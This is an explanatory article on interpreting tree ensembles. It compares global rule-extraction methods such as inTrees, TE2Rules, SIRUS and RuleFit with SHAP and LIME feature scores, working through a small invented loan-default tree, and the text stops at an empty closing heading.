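# Global rules and feature scores for tree models: how rule explanations combine with SHAP and LIME, and when the two agree or conflict

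## Tree models, rules and feature scores

A decision tree sorts cases through a sequence of tests on their features, such as a borrower's age or the length of a loan, and gives the same prediction to all cases that end in the same place. A tree ensemble averages or adds the outputs of many decision trees, sometimes thousands. Random forests and boosted trees are the best-known kinds. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) list finance, medicine and public health among the fields that use them, and found boosted trees more accurate than linear models and neural networks on all three medical datasets they tried.

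A single small tree is easy to read, but an ensemble of trees is not. Researchers have developed two broad ways to explain ensembles. Rule methods extract the if-then statements that the trees contain. Feature-score methods, the most widely used being SHAP and LIME, give each feature a signed number for how much it raised or lowered a prediction. Applied to the same trees, the two approaches can give a reader different impressions of what the model relies on.

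### A decision tree for loans

*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) defines a decision tree as a binary tree with a single root. Each inner node holds one feature and a threshold. A case goes left if its value for that feature is below the threshold, and right otherwise. Each leaf, a node with no children, stores an output value. A case starts at the root and follows the tests to a leaf, whose value is the prediction.

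A training algorithm grows the tree from the root down. At each node it tries the available features and thresholds, keeps the split that most improves the fit to the training cases, and repeats the search on each side until it reaches a limit such as a maximum depth. The search is called "greedy" because it takes the best immediate split and never revises it. In the simplest kind of tree, a leaf's output is the average outcome of the training cases that reached it. If a defaulted loan counts as 1 and a repaid loan as 0, that average is the share of defaults, which the tree uses as the predicted chance of default for new applicants who reach that leaf.

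The loan tree is a small invented model that works this way. It uses three features from the German Credit dataset, a standard benchmark of 1,000 credit applicants: the loan's duration in months, the applicant's savings in Deutsche Marks and the applicant's age. The pattern is roughly realistic. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest of 200 trees on this dataset and scored its features with three methods. Under all three, long durations, savings under 100 and the youngest ages pushed predictions towards "bad credit risk", though the methods disagreed about the effect of age among older applicants.

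The root of the loan tree tests whether the loan runs for more than 24 months. The tree splits longer loans by savings and then by age, and shorter loans by age alone, which gives six leaves.

| Rule | Duration (months) | Savings | Age | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | over 24 | under 100 | under 25 | 0.82 |
| R2 | over 24 | under 100 | 25 or over | 0.78 |
| R3 | over 24 | 100 or more | under 25 | 0.42 |
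| R4 | over 24 | 100 or more | 25 or over | 0.38 |
| R5 | 24 or less | any | under 25 | 0.22 |
| R6 | 24 or less | any | 25 or over | 0.18 |

Applicant P is 22, has savings under 100 and wants a 36-month loan, so P falls under R1, which gives a 0.82 predicted chance of default. Applicant Q is also 22 with savings under 100 but wants a 20-month loan, so Q falls under R5, which gives 0.22. The reference applicant, used for comparison with P and Q, wants a short loan, has savings of 100 or more and is over 25, and so falls under R6, which gives 0.18.

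P and Q differ only in duration, so duration accounts for the whole gap of 0.60 between their predictions. If P had savings of 100 or more, its prediction would drop from 0.82 to 0.42, but the same change would not affect Q's prediction, because the model does not use savings when the loan is short. Savings and duration therefore interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Interactions are a major reason for using trees, and they cause much of the difficulty in giving each feature a single score.

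### Every path is a rule

The table already lists the loan tree as a set of rules. Each row joins the conditions on one path from the root to a leaf with "and", then gives the leaf's output. The six rows are enough to reproduce every prediction the tree makes.

The same idea has a compact algebraic form. An indicator, written 1[...], equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it fails. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, write a rule as a product of indicators, so that a single failed condition turns the whole product to 0. One of their examples is a rule for people aged 18 to 33 who are unmarried and rent their home; satisfying it raises the odds of frequenting bars and night clubs. For R1 in the loan tree, the product is

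1[duration > 24] × 1[savings < 100] × 1[age < 25]

and it equals 1 for P and 0 for Q. Multiplying each rule's indicator by its output and adding the results gives the tree:

f(x) = v₁·1[x satisfies R1] + v₂·1[x satisfies R2] + … + v₆·1[x satisfies R6]

Here x is the applicant and v₁ to v₆ are the six outputs in the table. For P, the sum is 0.82 × 1 plus five zeros. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) use this identity as the starting point for their method of choosing a few good rules out of many. The identity puts rules and predictions into the same equation, so we can work out how a feature affects the output from which indicators it can switch on or off.

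A path can test the same feature twice, say duration over 12 and later duration of 24 or less, in which case the two conditions merge into one range. Researchers differ on which paths to count as rules. Friedman and Popescu take a rule from every node below the root, including inner nodes, so a tree with t leaves gives them 2(t − 1) rules. By their count the loan tree has ten rules, the six in the table and four shorter ones, such as "duration over 24" on its own. The advantage of counting only full paths to leaves, as in the table, is that every applicant satisfies exactly one rule.

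Rules also differ in coverage, which is the share of cases that satisfy a rule's conditions. Friedman and Popescu call it support and calculate it as the average of the rule's indicator over the training data. If 120 out of 1,000 applicants satisfied R1, its coverage would be 12%. The table doesn't show coverage, so R1, which has the most alarming output of the six rules, could apply to a quarter of a bank's customers or almost none of them.

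### Forests and boosted trees

A random forest trains its trees independently. Each tree gets its own random sample of the training cases and considers only a random selection of the features at each split, so the trees differ. The forest then averages their predictions. If three trees predicted chances of default of 0.82, 0.70 and 0.76 for P, a forest of those three would predict 0.76. Some forests take a vote on the class instead.

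Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. In XGBoost, one of the most popular boosting systems, a prediction is a sum of leaf scores, one from each tree (Chen and Guestrin, 2016). The system usually shrinks each new tree's contribution by a constant factor, which leaves room for later trees to improve the fit. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, the sum is normally a log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is then converted into the probability p. Feature scores for a boosted model therefore often come in log-odds, which few readers can interpret at a glance. The loan tree avoids this problem because it outputs probabilities directly.

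Since each tree is a sum of its rules, an ensemble is a larger sum of the rules of all its trees:

F(x) = Σₜ aₜ Σₗ vₜₗ · 1[x satisfies rule l of tree t]

In a random forest that averages its trees, the weight aₜ is 1 divided by the number of trees. In boosting it can be 1, with the shrinkage already included in the leaf values, and the sum may also include a starting constant. Unlike the rules of a single tree, the rules of an ensemble overlap. As *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (2021) points out, a case satisfies exactly one rule from each tree, so in an ensemble of n trees it satisfies n rules. A rule with an output of 0.82 therefore contributes only one term to the sum, and the model's prediction for someone who satisfies it could be quite different.

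*Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable* (2016) removes the overlap by dividing the input space into regions where every tree gives a constant output, and treating each region as a separate rule. This makes the rules longer and more numerous. Two trees with six leaves each can produce up to 36 regions, and every further tree can multiply the total again.

Even the overlapping rules soon become too many to read. Liu and colleagues calculate that 500 boosted trees of depth 6 contain 32,000 rules, since each tree can have 64 leaves. Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model had 6,765 trees of depth up to 4, so it could contain up to 108,240 rules. People accept this because an ensemble can be much more accurate than a single tree. When Liu and colleagues predicted household income from the 2022 General Social Survey, a single tree with four rules explained 28% of the variation in new data, and the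 500-tree ensemble explained 55%. They quote Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, as grading those forests "A+" for prediction and "F" for interpretability.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as P's 0.82, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all inputs. For a single tree the two are nearly the same, since P's rule explains P's prediction and the full list of rules explains the model. In an ensemble they differ more. The equivalent local explanation for one person in the mortality model would be a list of 6,765 rules, and Lundberg and colleagues dismiss such lists as unhelpful for most models.

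A feature can also matter globally but not for a particular case, or the other way round, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warn in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. In the loan tree, for example, savings can move the prediction by 0.40 for applicants with long loans, but they are irrelevant to Q.

A global rule explanation is a set or list of rules meant to describe the model's behaviour over all inputs. It gives the thresholds, the conditions that have to hold together, and the output that follows when they do. It does not show how much of the 0.82 in R1 is due to duration and how much to savings or age, because the rule assigns its output to the whole combination of conditions. For a large ensemble, the list can only be a selection or a simplification, and may get some predictions wrong.

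A SHAP value belongs to one feature in one prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP values as steps from a base value to the actual prediction. The base value is the output one would expect without knowing any of the case's features. The steps always add up to the difference between the base value and the prediction. If the reference applicant's 0.18 is the base value, P's three SHAP values must sum to 0.64 and Q's to 0.04.

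LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered versions of a case, and a LIME coefficient is a weight in that linear model. It estimates how the original model's output changes around that case when a feature's value, or a condition on it, changes. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings do not generally recover the SHAP values, so its coefficients may not add up to the same gap as the SHAP values do.

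Feature scores are local, but averaging their sizes over many cases gives a global picture. Averaging is convenient but can hide features that have a low average importance and still matter a great deal for a few individuals. Lundberg and colleagues found such features in the mortality model, so they prefer to plot every person's score instead of showing the average alone.

Scores also depend on the reference, which is what the input is compared with. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scoring methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method makes assumptions, and that the choice of reference is one that people should report. In the loan tree, P's scores can change with the reference even though P's application and the model stay the same. P differs from Q only in duration, so with Q as the reference, duration gets the entire 0.60 and the other two features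 get nothing. When the reference applicant is used instead, P differs in all three features, so savings and age can also receive a share of the credit.

Rules avoid this choice and seem more useful to somebody who wants a different outcome. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues rate rules above feature scores on what they call actionability, because rules show the boundaries a person would have to cross, while scores show what matters but not how to change it. That rating is a judgement, not a measurement, but it seems reasonable. The table shows P that a loan of 24 months or less would bring the prediction down to 0.22, and a large positive score for duration would not reveal that threshold. Neither kind of explanation establishes that a shorter loan would make P more likely to repay, because both describe the model, which may have learned a correlation that would not hold if P changed the loan.

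### Counting rules

A natural way to summarise thousands of extracted rules is to count how many mention each feature, which gives the feature's rule count. One can also count the rules that mention a particular range of a feature's values. In the loan tree, duration and age each have a rule count of six, and savings has a rule count of four. Counting splits instead puts age well ahead, because the tree tests age at three nodes and duration and savings at one each. Lundberg and colleagues describe split counting as the most basic global measure of importance and object that it ignores how much the splits differ in their effects.

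The outputs in the table suggest why that might be a problem. P's prediction would fall from 0.82 to 0.78 if P were 25 instead of 22, and from 0.82 to 0.22 if P asked for 20 months instead of 36. Yet age and duration each appear in all six rules, and every prediction requires checking both. The rules therefore leave open whether age matters as much as duration.

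## Extracting global rules from a tree ensemble

A forest trained on even a small dataset has far too many rules to list. *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* describes a forest of 100 trees that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. The forest was trained on 668 patients and contained 11,106 rules, about 17 per patient, with an average of nine conditions per rule.

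OptExplain, the method in that paper, simplified the forest in stages. It dropped tests that did little to separate the classes, merged repeated tests of one feature into a single range, and removed rules that came from inaccurate trees or whose leaves mixed classes. It then grouped the remaining rules by output and kept the few in each group that covered the most training cases. An automatic search chose the cutoffs by balancing the size of the rule set against its agreement with the forest. The final set had six rules, each with a single condition, such as "age over 27.5" as a sign of diabetes. A weighted vote among the rules each patient satisfied matched the forest's prediction for 92 of 100 new patients.

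Such high agreement from so few rules suggests that most of the 11,106 were redundant for this purpose. But rules with one condition can't show which conditions must hold together, and that information is much of the reason to read rules.

### Length, fidelity and structural similarity

A rule's length is its number of conditions, so R1 in the loan tree has a length of three. Adding a condition can only exclude cases, so longer rules tend to have lower coverage.

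Fidelity is how often an explanation's predictions match those of the model it explains:

fidelity = cases where explanation and model agree ÷ all cases

Accuracy, by contrast, measures how well predictions match what happened. If a model wrongly predicts that someone will default, a faithful explanation reproduces the mistake. When the predictions are numbers instead of classes, researchers usually measure the typical size of the gap between the two.

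High fidelity can mean little when one class is rare. *TE2Rules* (Lal, Chen and Mithal, 2022) tested the tool skope-rules on bank marketing data, where the model predicted "yes" for about 6% of customers. The tool found no rules for "yes", so its explanation amounted to always answering "no", yet its fidelity was 93.6%. Reporting fidelity for each class exposes the problem, since the figure for "yes" was zero.

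Structural similarity, which is how closely an explanation uses the same features as the model, can be low even when fidelity is perfect. Suppose a bank rejects everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 0.50. The loan tree then rejects applicants under R1 and R2 and accepts the rest. One short rule reproduces every decision: reject if the duration is over 24 months and savings are under 100, otherwise accept. Its fidelity is 100%, yet it never mentions age, which the loan tree tests on every path. The omission is harmless to someone who cares only about the decisions, because age never changes one, but it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the model uses age.

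### Methods that read the original trees

The most direct approach is to collect the paths of the existing trees, trim them and keep the best. The inTrees method, from *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (Deng, 2014), first extracts the conditions on each path, often only down to a set depth. It then recalculates each rule's output from all the training cases, because each tree in a forest was trained on only a sample of them. It also records each rule's coverage, length and error. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is the share of covered cases that the rule gets wrong.

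inTrees then prunes each rule by removing one condition at a time and checking how much the error rises. If the rise is below a threshold, such as 0.05, it drops the condition. R1 predicts default, but 18% of the applicants it covers repaid, so its error is 18%. Without the age condition, it would also cover the applicants under R2. If the two groups are equally large, the error becomes 20%, a rise of 0.02, so inTrees would drop age. But Deng also allows the rise to be divided by the original error. That gives 0.02 ÷ 0.18, or 0.11, so inTrees would keep age. If all four groups of long loans are equally large, dropping savings as well as age would raise the error to 40%, so inTrees would keep savings on either measure. Whether the bank's customers see age in the explanation could therefore depend on a technical setting they don't know about.

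The last step arranges the rules into an ordered list. inTrees picks the rule with the lowest error, breaking ties by higher coverage and then by shorter length. It removes the cases that rule covers, re-evaluates the other rules on the remaining cases, and picks again. It stops when no rule beats a default prediction, which goes at the end of the list. A new case receives the output of the first rule it satisfies. These lists are compact, but a later rule applies only to cases that every earlier rule missed, so reading it on its own can be misleading.

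Deng's demonstration uses an invented game in which a coach picks 10 players out of 20. The team wins if exactly one of players 1 and 2 plays, and the other 18 players make no difference. A forest of 100 trees trained on 100 games produced 1,923 sets of conditions. One rule predicted a loss when players 1, 2 and 19 were all absent. Pruning removed the irrelevant player 19, which raised the rule's coverage from 7% to 22% without adding errors. The final list had two rules that predicted a win and a default rule that predicted a loss.

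Across 20 public datasets, inTrees rule lists had significantly lower error than a single decision tree on 13 and significantly higher error on five, including German Credit (28.6% for the list, 27.4% for the tree). inTrees chooses rules by how well they predict the actual outcomes, not the forest's predictions, so its list can disagree with the forest.

Each inTrees rule comes from one tree, but the forest's prediction depends on all its trees. For example, a forest could consist of the loan tree and a second tree that outputs 0.10 for anyone with a guarantor. P satisfies R1, but if P has a guarantor, the forest averages 0.82 and 0.10 to get 0.46, which is below the bank's cutoff. A rule that describes this exception has to combine conditions from both trees.

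TE2Rules, by Lal and colleagues, builds such combinations for models that predict "yes" or "no". It begins with the rule at every node of every tree. It adds a rule to its list if the ensemble predicts "yes" for all the supplied cases that satisfy the rule, or for a chosen share such as 95%. It then combines the remaining rules in pairs from different trees, then in threes, and so on, until the list covers every case for which the ensemble predicts "yes". Finally, it discards rules that the others make unnecessary. Any case that satisfies no rule gets "no".

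The number of combinations makes the search difficult. A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes and can also contribute nothing, so T trees allow (2L)ᵀ combinations. Ten trees the size of the loan tree would give 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion. Lal and colleagues reduce the search by relying on the fact that adding conditions to a rule can never increase its coverage. Once a combination covers no "yes" predictions, their algorithm skips every combination that extends it, since none of those can cover any either.

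For a model of ten shallow trees that predicts income, TE2Rules had 100% fidelity with five rules. inTrees had 90.2% with 41 rules, and RuleFit, a method based on weighted rules, had 89.6% with 48. The comparison is somewhat uneven because each rival tool explained an ensemble it had trained itself. TE2Rules is also slow on larger models. In one test, combining up to two trees took 117 seconds and gave 97.2% fidelity, while combining up to three took another six hours and added 0.4 percentage points.

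Lal and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to the ensemble, but the algorithm checks each rule only against the data it receives. A rule could therefore match the ensemble's predictions for every earlier applicant it covers but not for a new one.

All these methods use fixed criteria for a good rule set, but Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, let the user choose the criteria. They use answer set programming, in which a person writes down facts, constraints and goals, and a solver searches for combinations that satisfy them. The facts are each candidate rule's conditions, coverage and accuracy. Constraints can exclude individual rules, such as those that cover less than 5% of cases. They can also compare pairs, excluding a rule if another candidate is better on accuracy or coverage and at least as good on the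 other. Other constraints limit the whole set, for example to five rules per class or 30 conditions in total. The goals might be to maximise accuracy and coverage while minimising the number of conditions that the rules share.

This approach produces very small rule sets. On German Credit, the solver reduced an average of 13,488 candidate rules from a random forest to two, which matched the forest's predictions for 85% of applicants. On most of the 14 datasets it selected a single rule, which was often too few. For a set of chess endgames, one rule matched the forest on 53% of positions, while RuleFit reached 97% with 276 terms. Takemura and Inoue set the solver to optimise accuracy and coverage but not fidelity to the forest, and they note that adding fidelity might help.

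### Methods that grow new trees

SIRUS, RuleFit and node harvest were designed to make predictions, not to explain an existing forest. Each grows its own trees from the training data and turns them into a smaller set of rules. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) adapts these methods to explain a forest by training them on the forest's predictions instead of the real outcomes. The methods then approximate the forest without using its trees.

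*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) keeps the paths that recur across many trees, on the theory that a repeated pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. Exact recurrence would be rare in an ordinary forest, because one tree might split duration at 23 months and another at 25, and the two paths would count as different. SIRUS therefore allows splits only at a few fixed points for each feature, typically the values that divide the training cases into ten equal groups. It keeps each path whose share of trees exceeds a threshold, then removes any rule that it could reconstruct from more frequent ones. The remaining rules are mostly short, since a path with many splits has more chances to differ from tree to tree.

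Each SIRUS rule has two possible outputs, one for cases that satisfy it and one for all others. In a seven-rule model of survival on the Titanic, the first rule gives men a 19% chance of survival and everyone else 74%. The model averages the outputs of its seven rules to make a prediction. It ranks a random survivor and a random victim in the wrong order 17% of the time, compared with 13% for a random forest that needs about 10,000 operations per prediction.

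The main attraction of SIRUS is stability, which Bénard and colleagues measure by fitting the method to different parts of the data and comparing the rule lists:

stability = 2 × rules in both lists ÷ (rules in list A + rules in list B)

The stability measure is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. For a version of SIRUS that predicts numerical outcomes, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, found stabilities between 0.58 and 0.96 on eight datasets. RuleFit ranged from 0.18 to 0.59 and node harvest from 0.23 to 0.52. The SIRUS lists were also shorter, with at most 12 rules, but this sometimes reduced accuracy a lot. For house prices, six SIRUS rules left 30% of the variation unexplained, compared with 13% for a random forest.

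RuleFit, by Friedman and Popescu, gives every rule a coefficient and adds up the coefficients of the rules that a case satisfies:

F(x) = a₀ + Σₖ aₖ · rₖ(x)

Here rₖ(x) is 1 if the case satisfies rule k and 0 otherwise. RuleFit chooses the coefficients aₖ to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty, λ Σₖ |aₖ|. This penalty, called the lasso, removes many rules by setting their coefficients to exactly zero, and a larger λ removes more. A coefficient of 0.20 on "duration over 24" would add 0.20 to the model's output for cases that satisfy the rule, while a negative coefficient would lower the output. Many versions of RuleFit also include linear terms for the original features.

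Bénard and colleagues attribute most of RuleFit's instability to the lasso. The rules "duration over 24" and "duration over 23" cover nearly the same applicants, so they fit the data about equally well, and a small change in the data can change which one the lasso selects.

In *Node harvest* (2010), Meinshausen uses weighted averages instead of sums. The method starts with about a thousand nodes from many trees and gives each a weight of zero or more. For every training case, the weights of the nodes that contain it must add up to 1. Subject to these limits, the method minimises the squared prediction error, and most weights turn out to be zero without any penalty. The prediction for a new case is

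F(x) = Σ wₘ μₘ ÷ Σ wₘ

where the sums run over the selected nodes that contain the case, wₘ is a node's weight and μₘ is the average outcome in it. Suppose P falls into two selected nodes, "duration over 24" with an average of 0.60 and a weight of 0.3, and "duration over 24 and savings under 100" with an average of 0.80 and a weight of 0.7. The prediction is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.74. Both averages are default rates in their own right, so they are easier to interpret than RuleFit's coefficients, which make sense only in combination.

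### The same predictions from different features

A method that learns only from a forest's predictions may use different features than the forest does. This matters most when features are correlated. Suppose nearly everyone in a bank's records who wants a loan for more than 24 months also wants to borrow more than 5,000 Marks. A new tree could then split on the amount instead of the duration and reproduce nearly all of the loan tree's predictions.

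The explanation would have high fidelity, but it would wrongly suggest that P could improve the prediction by borrowing less. The loan tree doesn't use the amount, so a smaller loan over 36 months would leave P's prediction at 0.82. Measuring fidelity on past applicants can't reveal the error, because hardly any of them combined a small loan with a long duration.

Extracting rules from the original trees reduces this risk, because every condition in the explanation then comes from the model. But the selected rules can still leave out features that the forest uses heavily, and their conditions may have been kept because they predict real outcomes well rather than because they influence the forest.

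### A comparison of 12 methods

The broadest test of these methods is the 2026 comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues. They trained random forests of 500 trees on 11 simulated problems, each repeated 100 times, and on 67 public datasets, of which 28 had numerical outcomes (regression) and 39 had classes (classification). They then explained each forest with 12 methods. Four were inTrees, SIRUS, RuleFit and node harvest. The other eight produce a single tree or a linear model, and four of them are important for the results:

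- SLIM fits a small tree to the forest's predictions and puts a linear formula in each leaf.
- CTree fits an ordinary small tree to the predictions, using statistical tests to choose the splits.
- MRT, the "most representative tree", selects the tree in the forest that is most like the others.
- ART, the "artificial representative tree", builds a new small tree that resembles the forest's trees as closely as possible.

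To measure structural similarity, Mairhöfer and colleagues compared the features in each explanation with those in every tree of the forest. They calculated the proportion of features that only one of the two used and averaged it over the trees, so a lower figure means greater similarity. The short rejection rule for the loan tree would score 1/3, because it differs from the tree on one of three features. The measure is rather crude because it ignores thresholds, the order of the splits and the size of their effects. In a simulation with only two features, ten methods got a perfect score.

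No method won on every goal. These were the leaders on the public datasets:

| Goal | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees, then CTree |
| Use the same features as the forest | MRT, then SIRUS | MRT, then inTrees |
| Use few splits or conditions | ART | ART, with CTree similar |
| Predict real outcomes | SLIM | inTrees |

SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 regression datasets, but its split count understates its complexity because it leaves out the formulas in the leaves. In classification, inTrees had the best average rank both for matching the forest and for predicting real outcomes, but in regression it was among the worst at predicting outcomes. This may be partly because Mairhöfer and colleagues used Deng's original selection procedure only for classification and a simpler ranking for regression.

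Fidelity and structural similarity can diverge widely in the simulations. In Deng's game with 20 players, RuleFit came closest to the forest's predictions but had low structural similarity, while inTrees and ART both identified only the two players who mattered. In several simulations with linear effects, a plain linear model closely matched the forest's predictions but used the features very differently.

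But rules that resemble the forest don't necessarily show which features are relevant. In a simulation with eight relevant features and 92 irrelevant ones, MRT was the most similar to the forest in its use of features. It used all 100, because trees in a forest often split on noise. Node harvest found a median of 87.5% of the relevant features and used no irrelevant ones, SIRUS found 75% and RuleFit 62.5%. Someone auditing the model should want to see the splits on noise, since they are part of how it works, but someone who hopes to learn about diabetes or credit risk should not.

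Size varied just as widely. In the regression simulations, ART used three or four splits and SIRUS about 15 conditions, while node harvest had a median of 103 components and MRT 671. MRT can't be made smaller without changing the forest, because it returns one of the forest's own trees.

The results also have gaps. Node harvest failed completely on 15 of the 28 regression datasets, and the study left SIRUS out of the classification tests because its software handles only two classes. RuleFit and ART each exceeded a 24-hour limit on every run for two large datasets. CRAN, the main archive of R software, had removed the packages for inTrees, SIRUS and node harvest after problems went unfixed, so users now have to rely on old versions. The study covered only random forests and methods with R software, and it left out TE2Rules and answer set programming. It is good evidence that the choice of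 method should depend on the goal, but it can't show which method would work best for a boosted model.

### What a rule count measures

A feature's rule count measures how often the extracted rules test it. This count helps find features the model never uses, or combinations that often appear together.

The count does not reflect a rule's coverage, so R1 adds one to the count for savings whether it applies to 12% of applicants or 0.1%. The count also does not reflect how much a split changes the output, so age and duration tie in the loan tree even though their effects on P's prediction are very different.

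Splits on one feature can inflate the counts of others. Without its age tests, the loan tree would have one rule for short loans, one for long loans with low savings and one for long loans with higher savings. Duration would appear in three rules and savings in two. Adding the age tests cuts each rule in two, which doubles these counts to six and four, although neither feature has become more important.

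Rule counts also depend on the extraction method. Age has a count of six in the full loan tree but zero in the short rejection rule, where duration and savings each have a count of one. These counts all describe the same model, so a rule count means little unless the reader knows how the rules were chosen.

Bénard and colleagues used SIRUS to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles and found no relation between how often a rule appeared in the forest and how much weight it received. A rule about temperature alone appeared in 29% of the trees and had a weight of 0.12. A rule that combined high temperature with low visibility appeared in only 6.3% but had the largest weight, 0.31. The longer rule appeared less often because it was more sensitive to changes in the data, but it explained more of the variation when it did appear.

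Chance can also produce high counts. In Deng's game, each of the four combinations of players 1 and 2 appeared in about 4% of the forest's rules, and a combination of players 5 and 12, who had no effect on the result, appeared in 3.4%. The counts barely separate the real pattern from the accidental one, but the rules' predictions separate them clearly. Rules with a given combination of players 1 and 2 always predicted the same result, while only 70% of the rules with the accidental combination did.

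Weighting the rules fixes part of the problem. A RuleFit rule adds its coefficient a to the prediction for a share s of cases and nothing for the rest, so the standard deviation of its contribution is |a| × √(s(1 − s)). With a coefficient of 0.20, this is 0.065 for a rule that covers 12% of cases and 0.020 for one that covers 1%. Adding up these standard deviations instead of counting rules would account for both coverage and effect. However, duration, savings and age would each still get full credit for the contribution of a rule like R1. Rule extraction does not provide a principle for dividing that credit among them.

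## How SHAP computes feature scores from a tree's rules

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley used cooperative game theory to show how to share a joint profit among players according to what each contributes. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's prediction as the profit. To measure contributions, it needs a prediction for every combination of features, with the features left out treated as missing. The simplest way to handle a missing feature is to give it the value from one fixed reference case.

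To explain P's prediction this way, we can start with the reference applicant and swap in P's values. There are eight combinations:

| Features taken from P | Rule that applies | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | R6 | 0.18 |
| duration | R4 | 0.38 |
| savings | R6 | 0.18 |
| age | R5 | 0.22 |
| duration, savings | R2 | 0.78 |
| duration, age | R3 | 0.42 |
| savings, age | R5 | 0.22 |
| all three | R1 | 0.82 |

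P's duration adds 0.20 to the prediction if P's savings are missing, and 0.60 if they are present. Shapley's method introduces the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. Duration comes before savings in half of the orders, so its average is 0.40. Savings adds nothing before duration and 0.40 after it, so its average is 0.20. Age adds 0.04 in every order. The three scores sum to 0.64, which is 0.82 minus 0.18.

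In general, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the set, M is the total number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

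Shapley proved that no other formula has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output with every feature present minus the output with every feature missing.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output gets zero, as the size of the loan would here.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get the same score.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

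A related property, consistency, means that a feature's score cannot fall when the model changes to depend on it more. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that several older measures lack this property. In their first model, a patient with both fever and a cough has a risk of 80, and anyone else has a risk of 0. The second model adds 10 for a cough and tests for the cough first. An older method, which credits each feature with the change in average output at its split, gives the cough 40 points in the first model but only 25 in the second, while the cough's SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. Split counts are also inconsistent, which is another reason to distrust rule counts as a measure of importance.

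Lundberg, Erion and Lee also showed the first model to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches SHAP's. This supports the formula only mildly, because a tree with two symptoms is far simpler than any ensemble.

### Sharing out each rule

Because of linearity, we can compute the scores one rule at a time and add them up. WOODELF, the algorithm in Nadel and Wettenstein's paper, does this by restating each rule in terms of which features are present and which are missing. For each condition on the path, it checks whether the applicant and the reference case meet it:

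- If only the applicant meets the condition, the rule needs that feature to be present.
- If only the reference case meets it, the rule needs that feature to be missing.
- If both meet it, the condition always holds and drops out.
- If neither meets it, the rule can never apply and contributes nothing.

R2 covers long loans to applicants with savings under 100 who are 25 or over. P meets the conditions on duration and savings, and the reference applicant meets the one on age. R2 therefore becomes

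0.78 × 1[duration present, savings present, age missing]

Suppose a rule with output w needs p features to be present and m to be missing. Nadel and Wettenstein prove that its contributions to the Shapley values are

- w ÷ [p × C(p + m, p)] for each feature that must be present
- −w ÷ [m × C(p + m, m)] for each feature that must be missing

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Features that the rule does not need get nothing from it and do not affect the other shares.

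These expressions count the orders in which adding a feature changes whether a rule applies. R2 applies when duration and savings have been added and age has not. Adding duration makes the rule apply only in the order savings, duration, age, which is one of six possible orders, so duration gets 0.78 ÷ 6 = 0.13. Savings gets the same for the order duration, savings, age. Adding age stops the rule from applying in both of those orders, so age gets −0.78 × 2/6 = −0.26.

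The same calculation for all six rules gives P's scores:

| Rule | Must be present | Must be missing | Duration | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (0.82) | duration, savings, age | none | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| R2 (0.78) | duration, savings | age | 0.130 | 0.130 | −0.260 |
| R3 (0.42) | duration, age | savings | 0.070 | −0.140 | 0.070 |
| R4 (0.38) | duration | savings, age | 0.127 | −0.063 | −0.063 |
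| R5 (0.22) | age | duration | −0.110 | 0 | 0.110 |
| R6 (0.18) | none | duration, age | −0.090 | 0 | −0.090 |
| Total | | | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.040 |

R1, which P satisfies, contributes 0.82 in total, and R6, which the reference applicant satisfies, contributes −0.18. The shares within each of the other four rules sum to zero, so those rules only move credit from one feature to another. R1 alone would give the three features equal credit, but the other rules reduce age's credit from 0.273 to 0.04.

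Q's scores are easier to compute. Neither Q nor the reference applicant wants a loan of more than 24 months, so R1 to R4 cannot apply. Both meet the duration condition in R5 and R6, so the output is 0.22 if age is present and 0.18 if it is missing. SHAP therefore gives age the whole 0.04 difference and gives duration and savings scores of zero.

An ensemble requires the same steps for every rule of every tree, followed by one long sum.

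### What stands in for a missing feature

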